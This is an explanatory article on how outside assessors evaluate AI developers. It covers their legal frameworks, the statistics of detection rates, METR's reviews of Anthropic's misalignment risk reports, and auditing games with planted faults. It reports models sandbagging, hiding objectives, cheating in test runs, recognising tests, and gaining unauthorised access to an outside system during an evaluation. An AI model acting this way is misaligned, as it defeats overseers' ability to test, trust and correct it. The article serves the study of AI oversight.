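# Testing External Evaluation of AI Developers: What a Serious Risk Finding Shows About Whether the Framework Works

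## Who evaluates AI developers from outside, and under what rules

In an external evaluation of an AI developer, people outside the company examine its AI models, the safeguards around them and its claims about how dangerous they are. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and test the most capable general-purpose models, and decide largely on their own when a model is safe enough to use or sell. An outside assessment adds a second judgement, ideally from people who gain nothing from a release.

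The developer is the company being examined, and the assessor is the outside person or organisation examining it. Assessors are also called "evaluators" or "auditors", sometimes for the same work. Strictly, an auditor checks conduct against a fixed standard, and most AI assessors have had no such standard to use. A serious finding is a result that, if true, should change a decision about training, internal use, release or the stated level of risk. A favourable report is an assessment that agrees that the risk is acceptable.

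### What an assessor examines

The most familiar kind of test measures what a model can do. Assessors give the model questions or tasks and analyse the responses, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests cover a dangerous field, such as virology or hacking. Others measure independence, for instance by estimating the longest task a model can complete by itself, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. A model that refuses dangerous requests can look less capable than it is, so OpenAI gave biology and cybersecurity assessors versions of GPT-5 with and without the safety measures, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It also asked subject experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version that answers any request and score how much practical help they got. A serious finding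 from these tests would be that the model gives real help towards a weapon when the developer had concluded that it does not.

A model that can deceive its users may never do so, or may do so only when it has something to gain. Assessors of behaviour therefore look for lying, actions nobody asked for, and scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. They also look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. Some of this may show only in the model's written reasoning, which is why OpenAI let several organisations read that reasoning for GPT-5. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise results much beyond the specific settings of the test, and the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is watching. Mallen still thinks there is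 fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

An assessor can also test the safeguards by checking whether a determined user can get past the refusals and filters, or whether an AI agent working inside the company can evade the systems that monitor it. Sending questions to the model isn't enough to test all of this because, as Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the monitors cover every deployment and what staff do when they see something worrying.

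Finally, an assessor can review a developer's risk report, which is its published case for how much risk its models pose, and test the evidence and reasoning without repeating every experiment. OpenAI arranged such a review for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and retrain. Its staff had retrained the models to be as dangerous as they could make them, to estimate the worst that a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to do the same, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with assessors over several weeks and asked for recommendations. OpenAI says it changed the procedure in response, published a list of the recommendations it adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. A serious finding about a risk report may be that the conclusion does not follow from the evidence, or that the evidence is insufficient, even if the assessor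 finds no new danger.

### The main assessors

The field is small, a few dozen organisations worldwide by the estimate of Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, in NPR's report. These are the ones that matter most for what follows:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how much AI agents can do on their own and reviews developers' arguments about risk.
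- Apollo Research specialises in scheming and related behaviour.
- Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, and how to prevent it.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research organisation whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.
- SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests the biological capabilities of models.
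- The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that work with developers on testing.

Commercial firms have also begun to evaluate AI developers. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded assessors, who work inside a developer for a period with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Under a separate business relationship, Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to companies. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict of interest in either firm's press release.

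### What the rules have to settle

An assessment framework is the set of rules that determines what an assessor may examine, what access it gets, what it may publish and what must be done in response to its findings. It may be a contract, a public promise, a statute or a combination of these. Whatever its form, it has to settle five matters.

The scope of an assessment determines which questions the assessor may ask. If a developer hires an assessor to measure a model's biology skills, the assessor has no standing to comment on how the developer monitors its internal agents, even if that monitoring is bad.

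Access determines whether the assessor can answer those questions. With the least access, the assessor sends prompts to a model much as a customer would. More access may include the model's reasoning, versions without safeguards, internal documents and conversations with staff.

Too little time can undermine an evaluation even when the other terms are generous. NPR reported, based on SecureBio's own disclosure, that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before its public release, narrowed its work to fit, and then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several assessors have adopted, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, said the usual notice before a release is 10 to 14 days. The stage of development at which testing takes place matters as much as the number of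 days. Apollo Research writes that, until recently, outside tests often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release, whereas some of the worst risks may arise months earlier, when the developer is already using the model internally.

Publication rights determine who learns the result. Developers understandably want to keep trade secrets and security details out of print, and many frameworks allow redaction, which means the developer can demand that information be removed from an assessor's public report. Some go further, such as the contract terms OpenAI published in November 2025, which gave it the right to review and approve assessors' publications.

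Rules for external evaluation often leave out the duty to respond, which sets whether the developer must answer a finding, repair the fault or delay a release, or may do nothing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed included measurement standards, channels for telling outsiders about failed checks, and mandatory repair of deficiencies.

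### From informal tests to a White House accord

In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. Many people took this for an audit, so METR published a correction asking readers not to consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude and describing the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR worked under confidentiality agreements and had neither the right nor the responsibility to share its findings outside the companies. No one had formally committed to considering its results in deployment decisions. With GPT-4, METR could not retrain the model and never had the version that OpenAI released. At the time, METR's priority was to develop the science of evaluation so that others could one day do the auditing.

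Developers made more promises after that, but the promises were not much firmer. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". By the release of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI was coordinating external tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. All of this still depended on the developer's consent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

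Pressure for outside evaluation rose in the summer and autumn of 2026, after several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during testing. The best-known case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for assessors with access similar to that of employees. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that, according to Rubio-Licht, would require developers to embed outside evaluators.

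On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers that each company is to have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It contains no penalties and, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes, does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

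On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to hold a board review by 31 January. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place, and they have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

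### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no American law yet in force requires a developer to undergo an outside assessment. Three states have passed laws on the most capable models. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state, as Latham & Watkins explain in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

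California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the earliest of these laws. It protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, according to CBS News's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for failures such as not publishing a required document or not reporting an incident, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Neither law requires an independent audit. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in 2026 proposed adding rules on third-party verification.

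Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the Act requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year. A developer is large if its annual revenue, counting affiliates, exceeds $500 million and it has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a copy and a summary. It may redact them where needed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removed.

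The auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the Act's requirements, above all the duty to follow its own safety framework. The auditor does not assess whether the models are safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The auditor must explain any material departures and may recommend improvements, but the audit provisions do not oblige the developer to adopt them. A finding has legal force mainly where it shows that the developer broke a promise in its framework, because the Act makes those promises binding.

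Two California laws from September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate AI auditors. Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register from 2029 and meet rules on independence, and the state will give qualified organisations an official credential (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). An audit report must list remedies for the deficiencies it identifies. Developers do not have to commission an audit, but a court may consider one if someone sues over harm from a model.

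In the European Union, the AI Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them, NPR reports. The accompanying Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter but voluntary. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or an early search finds no suitable evaluator. They also commit not to go ahead with a model whose risks they themselves judge unacceptable. The Act itself requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. A serious finding from any source could bear on that duty, but the duty is general and does not require developers to follow an assessor's advice.

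None of these instruments makes an assessor's finding binding on its own. The White House accord has the plainest language about fixing problems, but nobody can enforce it. The American state laws that carry penalties mostly govern what a developer must disclose.

### The question behind the terms

Debate over these arrangements has mostly been about how many days evaluators get, which versions of the model they can test, and who must approve publication. These terms are easy to compare, and bad ones can make an assessment worthless, but good ones guarantee less than they seem to. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to get useful results from the access that companies have now promised. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines public evidence of how companies responded to evaluations, which is closer to the purpose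 of external evaluation.

A favourable report barely tests a framework, because the developer has no reason to withhold it, nobody has to delay a release, and any rules about repairs don't apply. Only a finding of serious risk can show whether an assessor is able to find a serious problem and make it known, and whether the developer then does anything it would not have done anyway.

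## What a test of the framework has to show

People who say that external evaluation works may mean that the tests are accurate, that the assessor would notice a serious problem, or that noticing one would change what the developer does. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence.

Accuracy is a property of the test alone. For example, METR can soundly estimate the longest software task a model can complete without learning whether the model conceals what it is doing. Whether the assessor would notice a serious problem also depends on its scope and access, and on whether anyone thinks to look in the right place. The effect on the developer depends on people the assessor may never meet, such as the executives who decide on a release.

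Cancer screening has the same structure. A laboratory can measure a substance in the blood correctly, but the screening programme will still miss most tumours if most tumours don't raise the level of that substance. Even a programme that catches nearly every tumour saves nobody if hospitals can't treat the patients.

### From a problem to a working repair

Suppose that a model does have a serious problem. An outside assessment leads to a repair only if the assessor detects the problem and reports it, the developer acts on the report, and the repair works. Each step has a probability, on the condition that the step before it succeeded. With figures made up for illustration, say that the assessor detects 60% of serious problems and reports 90% of those it detects, that the developer acts on 70% of the reports, and that 80% of the repairs work. The chance that all of this happens is

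0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30

So the problem remains about seven times in ten, even though each step is more likely to succeed than fail. If all four steps succeeded 90% of the time, about one problem in three would still remain.

Better detection would raise the total more than better reporting would. If the assessor never missed a serious problem, the total would rise to 50%, but if it reported everything it detected, the total would rise only to 34%. Better publication rights therefore help only modestly when the assessor misses many serious problems. However, a contract that let the developer suppress two of every three reports would cut the total to 10%.

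The probabilities also depend on how disruptive the repair would be. A developer has little reason to resist a repair that takes an afternoon, but if the repair would delay a major release by three months, it has reason to dispute the evidence, ask for redactions or settle for a partial repair. A record built from findings that were easy to repair will therefore overstate how well the framework works for those that are hard to repair. The steps also affect each other, since a developer that would ignore a private memo may act once the public has read it.

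Someone other than the developer also has to retest the repair. If they find that it works, it counts as a verified fix. Without a retest, the last figure in the multiplication is based only on the developer's opinion that the repair works.

Even a verified fix may not be a result of the assessment, because the developer might have found and repaired the problem anyway. The counterfactual effect of an assessment is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done without the assessment. Suppose the developer would have repaired 25% of its serious problems on its own, and the assessment would lead it to repair 30%. If the 30% includes all the problems the developer would have repaired anyway, the assessment raises the total from 25% to only 30%. If the two sets of repairs are statistically independent, the total rises to about 48%. An assessor who thinks like the developer's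 own staff and reads the evidence they selected will bring the total closer to 30%.

Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without the assessment, so the assessment's effect always has to be inferred. Dated records help, such as an internal ticket from before the assessment or an answer that changed after the assessor questioned it. Some effects may not appear in any finding. A developer that expects an external assessment may fix problems before it starts, or may relax its own checks and rely on the assessors to catch what it misses.

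### How much a favourable report is worth

A favourable report should make a serious problem seem less likely. How much less depends mainly on the detection rate, the probability that the assessor finds a serious problem if there is one. The false alarm rate, the probability that the assessor reports a serious problem when there is none, also matters. If a test measured only the detection rate, an assessor could score perfectly by reporting a serious problem in every model.

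Bayes' rule combines these rates with a prior, the estimated probability of a serious problem before the report came out. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 200 have a serious problem, so the prior is 20%. The detection rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 5%.

Of the 200 models with a serious problem, the assessor catches 120 and gives the other 80 a favourable report. Of the 800 sound models, it wrongly reports a serious problem in 40 and gives 760 a favourable report. That makes 840 favourable reports, 80 of them for models with a serious problem. A favourable report should therefore lower a reader's estimate of the risk from 20% to about 9.5%, roughly half.

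If the detection rate drops to 10% and everything else stays the same, the assessor catches only 20 of the 200 bad models. The other 180 get a favourable report, along with the same 760 sound ones. The share of favourably reported models with a serious problem is now 180 out of 940, or about 19%. The reader started at 20%, so a favourable report adds almost nothing to what they knew.

In general, with a prior p, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f, the chance of a serious problem after a favourable report is

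p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The same counting gives the chance of a serious problem after an unfavourable report. With a prior of 20% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the results are:

| Detection rate | Chance of a serious problem after a favourable report | Chance after a report of a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 33% |
| 60% | 9.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 82% |

A report of serious risk changes the estimate more than a report of no serious risk in every row, because false alarms are rare in this example. If the detection rate fell to 5%, the same as the false alarm rate, neither kind of report would change the estimate.

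Readers can't tell the detection rate from the report, because a careful assessor and an incompetent one can publish the same favourable sentence. That sentence is much stronger evidence when it comes from the careful one. Readers can also disagree about the prior. Someone who starts at 2% instead of 20% ends a little under 1% after a favourable report with a detection rate of 60%, so two people can read the same report, reason correctly and still disagree widely.

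A second favourable report would lower the 9.5% to about 4%, but only if the second assessor's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If both assessors relied on the same document from the developer, they probably missed the same things, and the second report adds little evidence.

Real reports also do not divide neatly into favourable and unfavourable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

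### Hard cases

Suppose an assessor has completed twenty assessments and never reported a serious problem. If one model in five has such a problem, and the assessor has a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, each assessment has a 16% chance of ending in a serious finding. The chance of twenty in a row without one is about 3%. With a detection rate of 10% and the same false alarm rate, it is about 29%. The clean record is therefore evidence of a low detection rate, unless serious problems are much rarer than one in five. The record alone can't show whether the assessor is poor or the models were sound, which is the reason to plant faults deliberately and see which assessors find them.

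The number of small defects an assessor reports does not directly show whether it would catch a large one, although an assessor that reports forty every time looks more useful than one that reports few. A high count may even help the developer, which can fix all forty and advertise the total. Small defects do matter when the developer's own checks should have caught them and didn't, because the same gap in those checks could let a more serious one through.

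If the developer already knew about the problem, the finding still counts towards the assessor's detection rate, provided nobody told the assessor about it. The finding may have had no effect on the repair if the developer was already working on one. If the developer had left the problem unfixed and acted only because an outsider now knew, the assessment had a large effect even though it discovered nothing new.

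A developer can have an impressive repair rate while fixing only the easy problems. If an assessor reports eighteen minor faults and two serious ones, and the developer repairs only the minor ones, its repair rate is 90% overall but zero for the serious faults. A useful report of repair rates has to separate serious findings from the others, and should include some account of what the developer spent or gave up to make the repairs.

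The most awkward case is a true verdict reached for a bad reason. Suppose an assessor declares a model safe because it behaved well in tests that it could recognise as tests, and the model really is safe. A dangerous model would have received the same verdict, but someone who judged the assessor by results alone would see no fault. A test of the framework therefore has to examine the assessor's argument as well. METR (2026) drew this distinction when it reviewed Anthropic's case about automated research in May 2026. It found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on the report's evidence alone.

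### METR's reviews of Anthropic's misalignment claims

Between October 2025 and October 2026, METR published reviews of three Anthropic risk reports on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk each time, but its reasons and doubts changed from review to review.

#### October 2025: Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

The earliest of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), was a trial run. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across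 conversations.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. It had read an unredacted draft, an internal Anthropic team's critique and sample data from the company's tests, and had asked staff questions. METR fully accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, but only "mostly" agreed with the other two arguments.

METR's main doubt concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic expected that a model would have to work out any deceptive plan there, where monitors could read it. METR replied that some misaligned reasoning might be almost instinctive and never be written out. Opus 4 might also have learned in training to recognise a test without writing about it. If so, its good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests would be weaker evidence than the company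 thought. METR still considered this unlikely to create significant risk, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were so limited.

The review also changed the report. Anthropic had first told METR that training put a negligible amount of pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Because Anthropic changed its answer after METR's question, this is close to direct evidence that the review made a difference. Bowman and colleagues also wrote that work with METR and the internal reviewers supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models, to keep their reasoning faithful and easy to monitor. It is unclear how much of that to credit to METR, since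 the internal reviewers were doing a similar job.

METR could check only some of what Anthropic told it. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the effective computing power used for successive models, although these were among the few redacted details that mattered to its conclusions. To catch misstatements, it planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to a list of key assumptions, but it completed only one interview before it finished the review. When METR announced the review, it said that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on good faith and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the process.

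#### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and a revision from 3 March. METR advised readers to rely on its review of the February version, because that was the version it had originally received. The revision is still useful for comparing what METR criticised with what Anthropic changed.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covered the revised version and again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR's verdict was "Uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment. METR expected that the model could recognise many test scenarios as artificial. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. In METR's own measurements, Opus 4.6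 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although METR did not use identical procedures for the two models.

METR was also unhappy with the evidence that the model's abilities were limited. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, though it was very unsure how much. It recommended replacing the survey with a more rigorous test.

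Private answers from Anthropic sometimes eased one concern and raised another. The company told METR that its experiment on how well the model could carry out a hidden side task had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

Anthropic's improvements to the document led METR to drop two issues it had graded significant and six it had graded minor. METR also wanted changes to the safeguards themselves, such as monitoring close to 100% of the company's internal use of its coding agent, Claude Code, instead of 10%. The number of issues resolved is therefore a poor guide to how much safety improved.

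METR calls a disagreement critical if it would probably change a report's main conclusion. It raised no critical disagreements in either the 2025 review or this one. So neither review contained a serious finding about the level of risk or could show how Anthropic would respond to one.

Anthropic could also veto publication but did not, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This permission was useful because readers who know about a review can draw their own conclusions if it never appears.

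METR agreed partly because of evidence from outside the report. It wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Five months later, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that an earlier search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the set contained an incident from January 2026 in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity evaluation. The people running the test had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

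This weakens the general argument from a lack of incidents, although it happened in a test and so does not contradict what METR wrote about public use. The argument depends on how thoroughly people look for incidents, and METR had recommended in its 2025 review that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting them and sharing them with reviewers. The discovery also supports outside assessment, since Anthropic found the transcripts while preparing material for an assessor.

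#### October 2026: the August risk report

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company attributed the increase to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but said its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believed.

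METR responded in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight because they had worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic again held a veto and could redact any part of the review, but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk, as of July 2026, was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher level of risk. Some examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

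### What METR's agreement is worth

The three reports cover somewhat different claims about different models, so any trend across them is rough. Still, METR went from mostly agreeing that a model could not hide its intentions, to being uncertain, to calling the evidence far from adequate, while its overall verdict stayed favourable. That verdict depended heavily on the models' limited capability in 2025, and mostly on it by October 2026. In terms of Bayes' rule, METR's agreement came largely from a low prior and much less from a high detection rate. A reader who already believed that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe had METR's main reason before opening the review. That reason was good, but it will get weaker as models become more capable.

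METR, however, saw evidence that the public could not, and it was free to reach a different view. In 2025 METR confirmed that Anthropic's redactions were small, that the public version marked each one, and that the company's stated reasons for them were justified on balance. In March 2026 it downgraded one of its objections after receiving unpublished details about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. No outsider could have settled either point from the published report. The withheld examples in the October 2026 review are stronger evidence that the assessor did more than endorse the developer's conclusion, because the private material counted against Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues said so, and Anthropic let the criticism stand.

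So the agreement carries some information. If METR's detection rate were around 60%, the agreement would be enough to halve a reader's estimate of the risk. But the reviews do not establish the rate, and METR's doubts about its own methods are a reason not to assume it is high.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took a similar position when the 2025 review came out. He thought a detailed risk report, combined with this kind of review, could probably give a reasonably accurate picture of the current risk, as long as companies and their employees did not brazenly lie. But he said it was not yet clear how well the process would work once the risk was large, or plausibly large, and everyone involved was under more pressure. He was especially worried that a developer might pick a bad or biased reviewer.

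Pressure could lower several of the probabilities at once. In early 2026 Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR about a model that was already on sale and that both organisations thought was low-risk, so Anthropic had little to lose by being candid. A developer would have far more to lose if an honest answer could stop a release, and Anthropic was not in that position in any of the three reviews.

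## Testing assessors on planted faults

METR's reviews could not establish its detection rate because, in a real assessment, nobody can count the serious problems the assessor missed. Later incidents reveal some of them, but only those that somebody happens to notice. Anthropic wrote in 2026, after its models had broken into outside systems, that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviour before release "remains challenging".

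Comparing two assessors' findings gives a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. If each finds mostly problems that the other missed, many more probably remain. But assessors with similar methods tend to miss the same problems, which makes the estimate too low.

The direct way to test assessors is for one group to build a fault into a model and record what it is, then have assessors who don't know the answer try to find it. Researchers call this an auditing game. With enough planted faults, the share that assessors find estimates their detection rate, at least for faults of that kind. Estimating their false alarm rate also requires models without planted faults, and some of the best-known games had none.

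### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Reward models have flaws, and a model that exploits them can score well with answers its users would not want. Four teams then investigated the language model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the hidden aim (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

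Three of the four teams found the fault, but all four were looking for the same one, so 75% is not a general detection rate. The result shows that competent teams can differ on one problem, but it is little evidence of how many different problems any of them would catch. The game also had no clean model, so it could not reveal false alarms.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the same challenge to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the rate to 42%. The agents succeeded mainly because they had tools for interpreting the model's internal activity and a search engine for its training data. An outside assessor who can only send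 prompts has neither. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may overstate the agents' ability.

### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute included clean models in its game, and they caused most of the mistakes. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which sandbagged. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on many kinds of task unless the prompt contained a password, and Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The builders gave two of the three clean models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning, to make them look suspicious.

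The assessors first had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, but they could not train the models. They correctly identified Oak as a sandbagger, but they also rated each of the three clean models more than 90% likely to be one, and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy.

The organisers then allowed training and another 80 person-hours. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores so sharply that the assessors identified it as a sandbagger, and the same method led them to clear one clean model. But their estimate that Oak was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%, so they no longer identified it as a sandbagger. Training access raised the number of correct verdicts from one in five to two in five, but the assessors still caught only one of the two sandbaggers and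 still accused two clean models.

The assessors' mistakes were partly due to a lack of time. They never got round to training any model on the hacking exercises, or to training one of the clean models at all. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have exposed Oak and reduced their suspicion of the clean model. Some false alarms would still have been hard to avoid, because training on a correct example sometimes improves an honest model too. Taylor and colleagues decline to calculate a detection rate from one team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game. But this kind of training reliably removed sandbagging, and they recommend that developers use it whether or not anyone can tell which models are sandbagging.

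### What AuditBench measures

Researchers can get a larger sample by building many faulty models and having AI agents assess them. The AuditBench collection contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The builders trained all of them not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

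The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with its best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many different fragments of text for the target to continue, outside the usual conversation format, and it didn't need access to the target's internals. Tools that do read the internals helped the agent on the easiest models but made it slightly worse on the harder ones. This is nearly the opposite of the result in the hidden-objective game, where such tools were key.

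Much of the difference comes from the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination of methods and 22.2% on the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. An assessor's detection rate therefore depends on how the fault came about, which nobody knows in a real assessment.

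The agent also did not always use the access it had. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it a simpler version of the text-completion tool, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of its attempts. An assessor whose contract grants generous access could likewise fail to use it.

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms on clean models. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) did check for false alarms when they used the collection to test another method in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They trained a fresh model to imitate a secretive one, and found that the copy picked up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of hiding it. Under the most direct questioning, the originals admitted their behaviour 22% of the time on average and the copies up to 65%. Copies of a model with no planted behaviour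 "confessed" to 12 of the 14 behaviours at most 1.5% of the time, but to the other two 16.5% of the time. The method worked much less well when the copy and the original did not start from the same base model, so an outside assessor would probably need an earlier version of the developer's own model.

### Sabotaged research

An assessor who reviews a risk report has to judge the developer's experiments as well as its models. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested people on this task in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. A researcher carried out ten new AI safety projects honestly, then produced twelve sabotaged versions designed to reach a wrong conclusion. Twenty-five assessors completed 104 reviews. For each review, they had 90 minutes of working time, the code and results, a log of the work, help from AI models, and as much computing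 power as they wanted for their own experiments.

The assessors flagged the project as probably sabotaged in 30 of 55 reviews of sabotaged work (a detection rate of about 55%) and in 17 of 49 reviews of honest work (a false alarm rate of about 35%). If the prior probability of sabotage were 20%, a favourable report from assessors like these would lower it only to about 15%. They were even worse at explaining what was wrong, fully identifying a planted flaw in 17% of the cases where they had the chance.

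Assessors who found one major flaw could still miss others. In one project, four of the five assessors fully identified a major flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none found either of the other two major flaws. A developer that fixed everything they reported would still have had a wrong result, and could have cited an outside review to support it.

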